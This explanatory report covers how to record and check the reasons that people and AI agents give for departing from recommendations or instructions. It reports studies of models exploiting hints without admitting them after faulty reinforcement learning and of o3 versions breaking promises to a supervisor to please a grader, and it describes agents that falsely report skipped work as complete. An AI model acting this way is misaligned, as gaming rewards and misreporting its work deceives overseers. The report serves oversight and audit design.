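For comparison, they put one model through the faulty reinforcement learning without preparation, and another after training it to ignore hints. The table shows the results for hints not used in the preparation. An undetected exploit is an answer that follows the hint without acknowledging it.

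| Preparation | Hints admitted, before → after reinforcement learning | Undetected exploits as a share of all answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| Training to ignore hints | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| Training to admit hints | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

Training the model to ignore hints looked like the best choice before reinforcement learning but was the worst afterwards, because the faulty reward taught the model to use hints again and it was now less likely to mention them. All three models ended up exploiting the hints at least 99% of the time. Training the model to acknowledge hints made most of this exploitation visible to anyone who read its reasoning, but did not reduce it.

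The result is limited because the model was small and the researchers already knew which hints to look for. Also, after reinforcement learning, nearly every answer to a hinted question followed the hint, so a model that always attributed its answer to the hint would have been right nearly every time. Turpin and colleagues therefore measured false admissions separately.

Hase and Potts built a check against false admissions into the training. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. A model can't pass by always attributing its answer to the hint, because the second model would then predict a change of answer even when the hint made no difference. With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the training raised the combined score by about 35 points. Prompting alone helped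 less, even when the prompt explained how the test works.

The gain was only about two points on more general questions about how the model would answer a related case. The training also did not carry over from hints for an answer to hints against one. This may be a serious gap for AI deviations, because an agent that refuses a task or skips a step has often encountered something that discouraged it from following its instructions. As in the experiment by Turpin and colleagues, the training allowed models to follow the professor as long as they admitted it.

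### Rewarding reasons that look good

If a developer rewards good reasons directly, an agent may learn to make them up. Suppose an agent earns an extra point whenever a reviewer accepts its reason for a deviation. An agent that has read 31 of 40 files could read the other nine to find out whether they matter, or it could claim without looking that they contained only test data and earn the same point for less work. Over many rounds, training would reinforce whatever wording reviewers accept, and the agent could go on skipping files.

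Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a reasoning trace pushes models to hide bad intentions instead of changing what they do. For example, if a developer punishes every trace that mentions cheating, the model may stop mentioning it but cheat just as much.

The methods of Turpin and colleagues and of Hase and Potts also shape what a model writes, but they first test whether the hint changed the answer. A reviewer who sees only the stated reason can't run that test, so they can judge only whether the reason is plausible. The confessions described in the previous section avoid part of this problem because they are scored separately from the task, but the judge still needs a way to know what is true.

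Leaving the reasons ungraded doesn't guarantee that they stay faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had found that similar training improved faithfulness modestly, but the gains soon levelled off. The effect evidently depends on the task and on how researchers measure faithfulness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning can increase how often a model uses hints without a matching increase in how often it discloses them.

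How strongly a model responds to such pressure depends on how much it tends to do what its scorer rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader (the automated process that scores the model) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

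| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The experiment works like a hint test, with a belief in place of the hint, and it shows that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. OpenAI never released these versions, and the beliefs were planted, so the figures don't measure how often the o3 that people used would have broken a promise.

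The late version often stated its choice explicitly in its reasoning trace, which helps anyone who reads the traces. But models can act on their beliefs about a grader without writing them down. In tests on two of the versions, 30% to 32% of transcripts contained reasoning about the grader, while 39% to 42% ended in an action aimed at pleasing it. So at least 7% of transcripts ended in such an action without any stated reasoning about the grader.

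Højmark and colleagues print another transcript that gives reason for caution about agents that seem well behaved. The model sided with users over the grader because, according to its trace, graders would reward it for doing so. If it had told the user only "I did it your way because you asked", it would have given a false reason for the right action.

Højmark and colleagues measured actions rather than stated reasons. But a grader may score stated reasons too, so a model that tries to please its grader will probably write the reasons it expects the grader to like. A company that scores the reasons in its log should expect them to become more persuasive over time, and shouldn't take this as proof that its agents deviate for better reasons.

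### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of evidence that people often can't report what influenced them. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. Forty per cent preferred the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone who was asked about it denied that it had mattered.

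The shoppers were in effect taking a hint test in which the hint was position, and nobody supposes they were lying. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions by working out a sensible reason, much as an outside observer would. A planner who gives "promotion" as the reason for raising a forecast may be doing the same.

An AI's stated reason is easier to test than a person's, because an experimenter can repeat the same decision many times with one thing changed. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it had influenced. In a bail case, a reviewer can remove the defendant's out-of-state address and run the model 30 more times, while a judge who has seen the address can't decide the case again without knowing it.

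### What an unfaithful reason is still worth

A stated reason commits its author to claims that others can check, even if it didn't cause the decision. In the earlier example, the agent said it excluded three marketing contacts because their records showed no consent date. A reviewer can see whether the dates are missing, look for other contacts without dates that the agent kept, and run the task again with the dates filled in. The missing date may also be a good reason to exclude someone, even if it wasn't the agent's real reason, and the user can act on it.

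Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much such commitments tell an observer. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make simple predictions and moral choices and to explain them. One task was to say whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different patient, once with its explanation and once without. The gain is a share of the largest possible improvement:

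gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. The explanations were useful, but even the best left nearly two-thirds of the observers' errors uncorrected.

A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's participants seemed to do little better than observers. The models Blandfort and Pawar tested did badly at a different task, forecasting how often they would misbehave.

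Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all the observers predicted wrongly. GPT-5.2 faced a choice between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The stated principle was false, but it implied a definite answer to the second case, so the inconsistency was easier to expose than if the model had only said "I weighed all the factors."

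In a task about predicting people's incomes, misleading explanations were most common when education or occupation changed between the two cases, while changes in sex or race made no difference. The misleading explanations were therefore not mainly a cover for prejudice. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have difficulty describing how they use the most relevant facts.

A more demanding kind of explanation requires the model to say what would have changed its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited the input in a way meant to change their own answer, and the researchers ran the edited version to see whether it did. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no such trend among commercial models, and suggest that size stops mattering once a model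 is moderately capable.

A form for AI deviations could also ask what would have to be different for the AI to follow the instruction. An agent that says it archived emails instead of deleting them because deletion is hard to undo should answer that it would delete them if the user could restore them. The reviewer can then rerun the task several times, telling the agent that deleted emails can be recovered for 30 days. If the agent still archives them in most runs, the reason it gave was at best incomplete.

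## Detecting bad-faith deviations from recorded reasons

A planner whose bonus depends on beating the sales forecast benefits when the forecast is low. Suppose this planner cuts a forecast from 600 units to 520 and falsely gives the reason "main customer is reducing stock". A manager who reads the form can't see the motive, but can check the reason by phoning the customer.

Without a reason requirement, the planner could have cut the forecast without explanation, as honest planners often do. Under the requirement, leaving the reason field empty is a violation, so a manager can act on it without proving a motive. But an empty field suggests bad faith only where honest people fill theirs in. Many doctors at the Riyadh hospitals gave no reason, and most of them were probably just busy.

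A false reason also contains claims that somebody can check. If the main customer is reducing stock, there should be an email or a call before the change and smaller orders after it. A planner who keeps sandbagging has to invent a new false reason each time or repeat an old one until someone notices.

Checking recorded reasons can expose bad faith only if false reasons are harder to sustain than true ones. A reason like "uncertain market conditions" is as easy to defend when false as when true, so checking it achieves nothing. Sometimes the honest person is even at a disadvantage. An experienced planner may have a sound hunch but no document to support it, while a dishonest one can search the week's emails for a fact that happens to justify the change.

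### Four ways to check a reason

| Compare the reason with | Question about "main customer is reducing stock" | How an honest reason could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Facts available at the time | Had the customer said so before the planner cut the forecast? | The planner heard it by phone and kept no note |
| Later outcomes | Did the customer order less? | The customer changed its plans |
| The author's reasons in similar cases | Does the planner also cut forecasts when other customers reduce stock? | Those customers differ in ways the log doesn't show |
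| Reasons that others give | Do colleagues who sell to the same customer mention it? | Only this planner talks to the buyer |

When comparing a reason with the facts, a reviewer should use only what the decision maker could have known when deciding. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), a manual for US bank examiners, directs them to ask whether a bank's own reviews test its reasons for denying loans against the facts the decision maker relied on at the time. The order of events matters too. HCAMag's *Eleventh Circuit revives deputy’s retaliation case against Richmond County Sheriff* describes a deputy who argued that the sheriff's office had prepared the termination report before interviewing the deputy about the incidents. If so, the interview can't have influenced the decision.

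Later outcomes are weak evidence of bad faith in a single case, because honest reasons often turn out wrong. For example, someone may record that a customer intends to reduce stock, and the customer may then win a large contract and order more. Some decisions, such as jailing a defendant, prevent anyone from observing the outcome that would test the reason.

Comparing decisions by the same person or AI can show that they use a reason selectively. If a planner cuts forecasts for customers who are reducing stock, but does so only in the weeks before the company sets bonus targets, the stock reductions are probably not the whole explanation.

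Comparing a person's stated reasons with those of colleagues can expose an excuse that only that person uses, although that person may simply know the customer best. The comparison fails when everyone has the same motive. If all the planners earn the same bonus, for example, they may all use the excuse that customers are reducing stock.

### Most flags are wrong when bad faith is rare

Suppose people make 1,000 overrides, 20 of them in bad faith, and a check flags 60% of the bad-faith overrides and 5% of the honest ones.

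| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad faith | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 61 flags, about 20%, are correct. The check is fairly good, since a bad-faith override is 12 times as likely as an honest one to fail it, but honest overrides are 49 times as common as bad-faith ones. A manager who treated every flag as proof of bad faith would wrongly accuse someone about four times out of five.

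Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching more bad-faith overrides does. If the check caught all 20 bad-faith overrides, the share would rise only to 29% (20 of 69). If it caught no more than it does now but flagged 1% of honest overrides instead of 5%, the share would rise to about 55% (12 of 22).

The manager could also flag only the overrides that fail two checks. If the checks were independent and equally accurate, about seven bad-faith overrides and two or three honest ones would fail both, so about 75% of flags would be correct. But this would miss nearly two-thirds of the bad-faith overrides, and real checks are seldom independent. For example, if a planner heard the customer's news by phone, an honest reason could fail both checks because the planner has no document from the time and colleagues who weren't on the call won't mention the news.

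### Patterns in one author's reasons

Many reasons from the same author provide much stronger evidence. Suppose that "customer is reducing stock" normally proves wrong 10% of the time, but proves wrong in 12 of one planner's 40 uses. Four would be typical. If each use independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of 12 or more wrong reasons would be

P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 12 to 40, ≈ 0.0004

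or about 4 in 10,000.

Suppose that 200 planners each use the reason 40 times. Four of them, the same 2% as before, use it in bad faith, and it proves wrong 30% of the time when they do. Flagging every planner whose reason proves wrong at least 12 times would, on average, catch 2.2 of the four and wrongly flag 0.07 of the other 196. About 97% of these flags would be correct, compared with 20% of single flags.

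Testing more authors raises the chance that an honest one will look suspicious through luck. The chance that at least one honest planner has 12 or more wrong reasons is about 7% among 200 planners and about 32% among 1,000. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 5% with 200 planners, a result must have a probability below 0.05 ÷ 200 = 0.00025. The minimum is therefore 13 wrong reasons (0.00009), because 12 (0.00038) is above that limit. If the manager tests five different reasons for each planner, there are 1,000 tests and the minimum rises to 14.

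The calculation also assumes that every honest planner has a 10% error rate. An honest planner whose customers change their plans twice as often has a 20% error rate, and would get at least 12 out of 40 wrong about 9% of the time. The uses may also not be independent, since one customer's change of plan could make ten entries wrong at once. Managers should therefore compare planners who have similar customers.

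Even a real pattern of errors may come from poor judgment, but that explanation is much less likely if the errors cluster just before the company sets bonus targets.

### How bank examiners review overrides of credit scores

Many American banks use a credit score to decide who gets a loan and let staff override it. Federal law prohibits banks from treating applicants differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. Examiners look for such differences partly by comparing the reasons for overrides. *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, describes the method.

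In a low-side override, a bank approves an applicant whose score was too low. Suppose the bank requires a score of 620, and a loan officer approves a white applicant with 600 because of a "long customer relationship". The examiner looks for rejected Black applicants who scored at least 600 and checks whether any of them had been customers for as long. In a high-side override, the bank rejects an applicant whose score was high enough. If that applicant is Black, the examiner looks for white applicants with equal or lower scores whom the bank approved despite the problem it cited for the rejection.

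An override log alone would not support this comparison. If the bank rejected a Black applicant with a score of 610, the officer was following the score and did not have to give a reason, so the examiner would learn about the ten-year customer relationship only from the full application file.

Examiners also look at what happens before the scoring. They can compare 50 rejected applicants from a protected group who scored just below the cut-off with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored just above it. They check whether staff recorded both groups' details the same way and gave them the same help. This could reveal the tactic of Polish employment counsellors who chose different answers instead of changing the computed profile.

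The OCC treats frequent use of "other" or "miscellaneous" as a reason for overrides as a warning sign, along with excessive overrides and long lists of criteria without guidance on which matter most. All of these give staff room to discriminate, but don't show that anyone has. If examiners find similar applicants whom the bank treated differently, they ask it to explain:

| The bank's explanation | How examiners assess it |
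|---|---|
| It was a close call | Not acceptable if the applicants were alike; possibly acceptable if they had different strengths and weaknesses |
| The officer had a gut feeling | Doubtful, unless the officer can name a specific fact about creditworthiness |
| One branch is stricter than another | The strict branch must have been strict with both groups, and the lenient one lenient with both |
| The bank is simply inconsistent | The bank must show that similar applicants from both groups got the favourable treatment about equally often |

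A bank that proves it is merely inconsistent avoids a finding of discrimination, but examiners warn it that its controls are weak.

Some reasons are too unusual to compare with other cases. Examiners may still accept such a reason if documents confirm the facts behind it, a prudent and unbiased loan officer would have considered it, nothing in the files suggests selective use, and the bank's account is consistent and reasonable. A dishonest officer can also pass this test by finding a legitimate fact that no other applicant shares.

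Bank examiners looking for discriminatory overrides have an easier task than someone trying to prove bad faith. Unequal treatment can be illegal even if the bank did not consciously intend to discriminate, so examiners don't have to establish what the loan officer was thinking. The examination procedures are not evidence of how many discriminatory overrides examiners catch.

Recent changes in the law have left this comparison of override reasons in place. In July 2025 the OCC stopped examining for disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than another, but according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), it still looks for unequal treatment of individuals. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) list no new edition of the handbook up to early December. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises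 the largest banks, now concentrates on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Comparing override reasons yields mostly indirect evidence, so it may carry less weight with the Bureau.

### Pretext in court

Lawyers call a stated reason that hides the real one a pretext. A well-known recent example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, against the Census Bureau's recommendation. His stated reason was that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act.

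On its face, the explanation held up. The Court found that the evidence supported the Secretary's choice and that the Secretary had explained it reasonably. But the government's internal records told a different story about how the request came about:

1. The Secretary began working on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record linked this to the Voting Rights Act.
2. The Secretary's policy director did not know why the Secretary wanted the question, but saw it as part of the job to "find the best rationale".
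3. The director first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Department of Justice, neither of which enforces the Act.
4. The Justice Department's civil rights division became interested only after the Secretary contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter making the request.
5. After sending the letter, the Justice Department declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

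The Court concluded that the only stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and returned the decision to the department, without ruling that a citizenship question was unlawful in itself. A reviewer who had compared the reason only with the evidence for the policy would have missed that it seemed contrived. The Court could see this from the timeline, which came from more than 12,000 pages of internal documents that the government had first left out of the record. Few organisations could examine an ordinary override so thoroughly.

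The Court also said that judges must normally judge an agency by the explanation it gave at the time, and may look into officials' motives only after a strong showing of bad faith. They can't reject a stated reason merely because the agency had other, unstated ones. By the same standard, if a planner cuts a forecast because a customer really is reducing stock, that reason is not a pretext even if the planner also welcomes the effect on the bonus.

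Justice Thomas, joined by two colleagues, disagreed with the pretext finding, arguing that the evidence proved at most that the Secretary had favoured the question from the start and then looked for support, which is common in government. He feared endless disputes over internal documents, because political opponents can easily accuse officials of hidden motives. His concern resembles the base-rate problem, because if judges often investigate weak suspicions, many of the officials they investigate will have acted honestly.

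Employment law relies on the concept of pretext much more often. An employer accused of firing someone illegally gives a lawful reason, and the employee tries to show that it is false. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a false explanation is circumstantial evidence of discrimination and can be quite persuasive. A jury may infer discrimination from it but doesn't have to. People also give false reasons to avoid embarrassment or to spare someone's feelings.

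Employees often try to show that their employer's explanation changed. *An Employer Told Two Different Stories About One Firing* (The Employer Handbook, 2026) describes a meat processing company that fired a 59-year-old sales manager. The company told the federal agency investigating the complaint that the only reason was the manager's refusal to relocate in 2019. It later told the court that the reason was a round of job cuts in 2021. A magistrate judge recommended letting the age discrimination claim proceed, but a district judge still has to decide.

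The change in reasons can be subtler. Call The Right Attorney (2026), a law firm, describes an August 2026 ruling on an employee named Stewart. According to Stewart, a recycling company first blamed the way Stewart spoke to a particular person and later cited broader "belligerent and insubordinate conduct". The appeals court found a genuine dispute over whether the reason was false or had changed, and revived the claim. Lally (2025), in *Inconsistent Reasons Provided for Performance Plan Suggest Pretext*, reports a similar result for an engineer whose employer gave inconsistent explanations for imposing an unattainable performance plan.

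The Employer Handbook's *Shifting Reasons and Skipped Steps* explains that adding detail to a stated reason does not necessarily change it. An employer cited both an overlong lunch break and a declining work ethic, and the court treated the lunch as an example of the broader concern. The employees said they had not been late, but the court asked what the decision maker had believed at the time, because an honest mistake is not a pretext.

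A reason log helps with disputes over bad faith because it records the first explanation and its date before anyone complains. A planner who explained a cut in March by writing "main customer is reducing stock" can't easily claim in September that it was about a delayed shipment. The log also protects honest authors, who can show that their explanation hasn't changed since before the trouble started. However, it gives everyone a motive to write reasons broad enough to support any later defence.

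### What a language model can learn from written rationales

A manager can't run these checks on thousands of entries by hand. A language model can read them all, but it is less obvious what it could infer from the text alone. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested whether the way people explain a forecast predicts its accuracy.

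The researchers used 55,463 forecasts with written rationales from a tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies or relying on gut feeling. The researchers combined each rationale's scores into one number and compared it with the forecast's accuracy relative to other people's recent forecasts on the same question. Scoring all the rationales cost about $400.

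For single forecasts, the correlation between the combined score and accuracy was 0.19, compared with 0.06 for older methods of text analysis. The combined score still accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. For a forecaster's average over a season, the correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.39 for the older methods. Averaging removes much of the luck in individual outcomes, which is also why 40 reasons from one planner are more informative than a single reason.

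Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the probability matched the rationale and when the rationale cited facts or considered timing. They tended to be less accurate when the writer was extremely confident, oversimplified the question or looked only for supporting evidence. The scores were better at finding weak forecasts than excellent ones. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine groups by score, accuracy improved by 0.09 points on their scale between the lowest group and the third lowest, but by only 0.01 within the middle third and 0.02 within the top third. A company could therefore use such scores to choose which overrides to review, but not to decide which ones to trust without checking.

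Other forecasters had rated a subset of 5,190 rationales for usefulness, and their ratings correlated less with accuracy than the model's scores did (only 0.07 against 0.23). They gave much higher ratings to longer rationales, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. In a second dataset, people were slightly better than the model at judging single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16) but worse at judging forecasters (0.33 against 0.46).

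Where a track record exists, it is more useful than the text. A forecaster's accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the text score. Karvetski and colleagues had to discard rationales of fewer than ten words. Ten stock phrases made up about 175,000 of the tournament's 424,764 rationales, and "Affirming prior forecast" alone appeared more than 37,000 times. Most of the justifications doctors wrote in Chicago would probably have been too short to score.

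The study by Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy, and a dishonest person may be accurate. A planner who knows that customers will buy 600 units and reports 520 could get a good score by writing a careful, factual rationale, while a sincere planner who trusts a hunch would get a bad one. People who know how the scoring works can also write what it rewards. The study tested only human forecasters, and Karvetski and colleagues caution that people may write a justification after deciding and that their results don't show that better reasoning caused better forecasts.

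### When an AI system writes the reasons

An AI system will fill in any text field, so an empty one is no longer a useful signal. But an agent can also depart from an instruction without making an entry. A reviewer can find such cases only by comparing the reason log with a separate record of what the agent did.

Checking reasons against the facts at the time also works well for AI agents, because software can record everything an agent opens and runs. If an agent says it skipped nine files because they contained only test data, a reviewer can check the record to see whether it had opened them. But an agent that has read hundreds of pages can nearly always find a true fact that supports what it did, much as the Commerce Department's staff looked for a rationale. The record then helps only if it shows that the agent acted before it found the fact.

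Checking stated reasons against later outcomes may work better for AI than for people, because one model can make thousands of similar decisions. Suppose a reason that should prove wrong 10% of the time proves wrong 15% of the time. In 40 uses, it would be wrong 6 times, and chance alone would produce at least that many errors about 21% of the time. In 400 uses, it would be wrong 60 times, and chance alone would produce at least that many only about once in a thousand times. Such a pattern doesn't prove that the model meant to deceive anyone, but it is a good reason to stop relying on that explanation. The reviewer should tally each new version of a model separately, because an update can change how it behaves.

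Consistent reasons are much weaker evidence of good faith from an AI agent than from a person. People who lie have to remember their earlier excuses, and courts can catch employers who forget theirs. An agent can read its previous entries and write a matching one in seconds. Reviewers should therefore compare the agent's decisions, as bank examiners do, instead of the wording of its reasons. They can also rerun a case with the cited fact changed to see whether the decision changes, as in the faithfulness tests.

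Comparing an AI's reasons with those of other models or people works only if they are independent of the AI. If ten copies of one model give the same reason, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, because the copies had the same training and may have the same fault. A model from another developer provides a better comparison, although it may have learned similar habits from similar text. A person who handled the same kind of case without seeing the AI's reason is even more independent, but costs far more to consult.

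## Designing one record for human overrides and AI deviations

If a log stores only reasons, the reviewer has to search elsewhere for the information needed to check them, such as the original forecast or the eventual sales. One set of fields can hold both the reasons and this information, whether a planner changes a model's forecast or an AI agent departs from a planner's instruction. A shared log also lets the reviewer follow a decision that both the planner and the agent have changed.

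### Eight fields

| Field | What to store | Earlier finding it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original recommendation or instruction | The exact number or wording, which nobody can edit | Without the 600, nobody can tell that 650 is a change |
| Departure | What the person or AI did instead | Agents often report skipped work as complete |
| Author | The person, or the model and its version | Forty reasons from one author reveal far more than one |
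| Stated reason | A relevant fact that the default leaves out | "Physician approved override" and "flight risk" give a reader nothing to check |
| Evidence cited | A dated link to the email, file or figures | Planners readily explain random swings in sales |
| Expected effect | The direction and size of the difference the departure should make | Retail forecasters raised forecasts to avoid running out of stock, not because they expected more sales |
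| Outcome | What happened, compared with both the default and the departure | Fewer overrides don't show that decisions improved |
| Reviewer's finding | Whether the reason held up, and what should change | A log provides accountability only if somebody uses it |

The author needs to fill in only the reason, the evidence and the expected effect, which for a planner means a sentence, a link and a number. Software can copy the original, detect many departures, identify the author and add the outcome later. Including a number makes a vague reason like "promotion" easier to test, because a prediction of 50 extra units can be checked against actual sales, while "promotion" alone fits any sales figure.

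Some industries already require several of these fields. For drug manufacturers in the EU, *Content of an Audit Trail / Must an Audit Trail be printable?* lists the contents of an audit trail as who changed what and when, the original and new values, and the reason. According to *Audit Trail Review by the QP / Dealing with a Lack of Justification*, inspectors count a missing reason as a deficiency if the system could have recorded one, and whoever reviews the audit trail should be independent of the process.

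EU banking law also covers the outcomes of overrides. Under Article 172 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), banks that rate borrowers with their own models must document each override and who was responsible, then analyse how the affected loans performed, including separately for each person who overrode ratings. The article doesn't explicitly require a reason for each override.

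These rules assume that the author is a person. In *Agent Auditing Architecture*, a draft internet specification, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that auditors need linked records of people's approvals and agents' actions. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) comes closer to a shared reason log. In its design, a supervising agent records every proposal it declines and the rule the proposal would have broken. Nobody can delete an entry, and in some versions a person can also write to the log.

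### Making sure nothing is missing

Suppose an agent asks to refund a customer $450. A checkpoint approves the refund, the agent pays, and the database crashes before it saves the approval. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) uses this example to show that a log can be incomplete even if no one has tampered with it. Many secure logs use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a code computed from the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. But if the newest entries are missing, the shorter chain is still valid.

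The checkpoint that Shaw tested saves each decision before it answers the agent. If it can't save the decision, it gives no answer, and an agent with the strict setting doesn't act. Shaw crashed, froze or slowed parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached an agent was in the log. With a database setting that reports entries as saved slightly before they are, the log lost seven decisions in crashes over five runs, and every chain still passed the check.

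A log entry doesn't prove that the action happened. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions (3.6%) arrived after the agent's two-second deadline, so the log also needs confirmation of what the agent did. The slowdown from saving first hardly matters for a reason log, because even on a laptop the system typically handled about 58 decisions a second for one organisation.

The checkpoint can't record that an agent skipped nine of 40 files, because the agent never asks permission to skip them. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), another draft specification, points out that a log of actions can't represent something that didn't happen, and proposes recording decisions instead. An organisation could apply this idea by listing all 40 files before the agent starts. Each file would then need either a record that the agent opened it or a reason for skipping it.

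*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain personal data and the agent's reasoning, which makes it attractive to attackers. Linking to a customer's email instead of copying it into the log would reduce the privacy risk, provided the organisation keeps the email and limits who can open it.

### Trip.com's forecasting agent

The travel company Trip.com has built a forecasting agent whose log contains most of the eight fields. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* describes how it works:

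1. A forecasting model called TimesFM predicts daily ticket sales from past sales. The agent can't change this baseline.
2. A language model looks up holidays, sales in earlier periods and lessons from its previous forecasts.
3. It revises a copy of the baseline through a few permitted actions, such as multiplying the figures for a range of dates or replacing those for particular days.
4. Software checks each change, and can reject one that duplicates or conflicts with another.
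5. The log stores each accepted change with its reason, evidence and a confidence score.
6. When the actual sales come in, the system compares them with both forecasts and stores what it learned in a memory for later use.

The agent also has instructions to make no change if the baseline already reflects an event. This guards against counting a promotion or holiday twice, as in Meehl's cinema example.

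The main test covered the Spring Festival of February 2026 on one Chinese air route. The baseline predicted 842 to 1,449 sales a day for the holiday, in units that Trip.com rescaled to hide the real volumes. The agent found that sales during the 2025 holiday had ranged from 347 to 523 a day, and replaced the baseline with day-by-day figures from that year. The agent's forecast had an average percentage error of 32.84% for the holiday, compared with 262.76% for the unrevised baseline and 155.95% for Prophet, a common forecasting tool that had the holiday dates.

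For this change, the log lists the 2025 dates that the agent used, which cover eight days, but the 2026 holiday lasted nine. A reviewer can see the mismatch at once and ask where the figure for the ninth day came from.

The result doesn't show that recording reasons made the forecast better. The agent used last year's holiday sales, and a simple rule that copied those figures might have done nearly as well without giving any reason. To isolate the effect of the reasons, Trip.com would have to run the same agent with the same information but without the reason and evidence fields. It would also have to test many routes and holidays, since a single route may repeat last year's pattern unusually closely.

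The agent's advantage was less clear in a longer test of 126 days with four holidays. Its average error was 185.7 sales units, compared with 259.8 for the baseline and 182.9 for Prophet, but its average percentage error was the lowest of the three.

Trip.com compared the agent with and without its memory over two ordinary weeks in January. With the memory, the forecast error was slightly higher in the first week (13.15%, against 12.35% without it) and lower in the second (5.23% against 7.96%). By the second week, the memory included records of sales exceeding the baseline by 2.5% and then by 18.1%, which gave the agent grounds to raise its forecast. Two weeks are too few to establish that the memory helps in general.

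### Errors that JudgeCast shares with human planners

*JudgeCast* separates the reason for a correction from its size. Its language model first marks how strongly each outside factor, such as expected electricity demand, should push the result above or below the base forecast. It then decides on a number. In one American electricity market, its failures fell into three main types:

- It corrected the forecast in the wrong direction.
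- It corrected a forecast that was already accurate.
- It kept correcting in one direction when the forecast had gone from too high to too low, or the reverse.

Fildes and Goodwin found that human planners also make the first two mistakes. Similar past cases generally supported JudgeCast's wrong-direction and unnecessary corrections, so a reviewer who read the evidence before seeing the outcome would probably have approved them. The reviewer's finding should therefore separate whether the reason was sound when the author gave it from whether the departure helped.

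JudgeCast is also a rare test of whether a model does better when it states its judgments before choosing a number. When the model had no memory of past cases, stating judgments first lowered squared error by an average of 3.4% across five electricity markets. However, mean absolute error rose in three of the five, and squared error rose on both longer-range tasks. Squared error gives extra weight to large misses, so stating judgments first may have prevented some of those while making ordinary errors slightly worse. This is weak evidence that giving reasons first improves an AI's corrections.

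### One case in both directions

Suppose a planner tells an agent to add 50 units to the forecast for every product on promotion. The software forecasts 600 units for one such product, and the agent leaves that number unchanged. The planner then raises it to 650. Trip.com's agent could face a similar conflict, because its prompt ranks users' instructions below past results as evidence.

| Field | Agent's entry | Planner's entry |
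|---|---|---|
| Original | Instruction to add 50 units, giving 650 | The agent's forecast of 600 |
| Departure | Left the forecast at 600 | Raised it to 650 |
| Author | The model and its version | The planner's name |
| Stated reason | The software already counts promotions | This promotion includes a television advertisement in the north, and earlier ones didn't |
| Evidence cited | The promotion calendar among the software's inputs | The booking for the advertisement |
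| Expected effect | Sales close to 600 | About 50 extra sales, nearly all in the north |
| Outcome | 644 sold | 644 sold, with 41 of the 44 extra sales in the north |
| Reviewer's finding | True, but left out the advertisement | Held up |

The final forecast of 650 matches the instruction, so a log that compared only the two would show no departure and would omit the disagreement.

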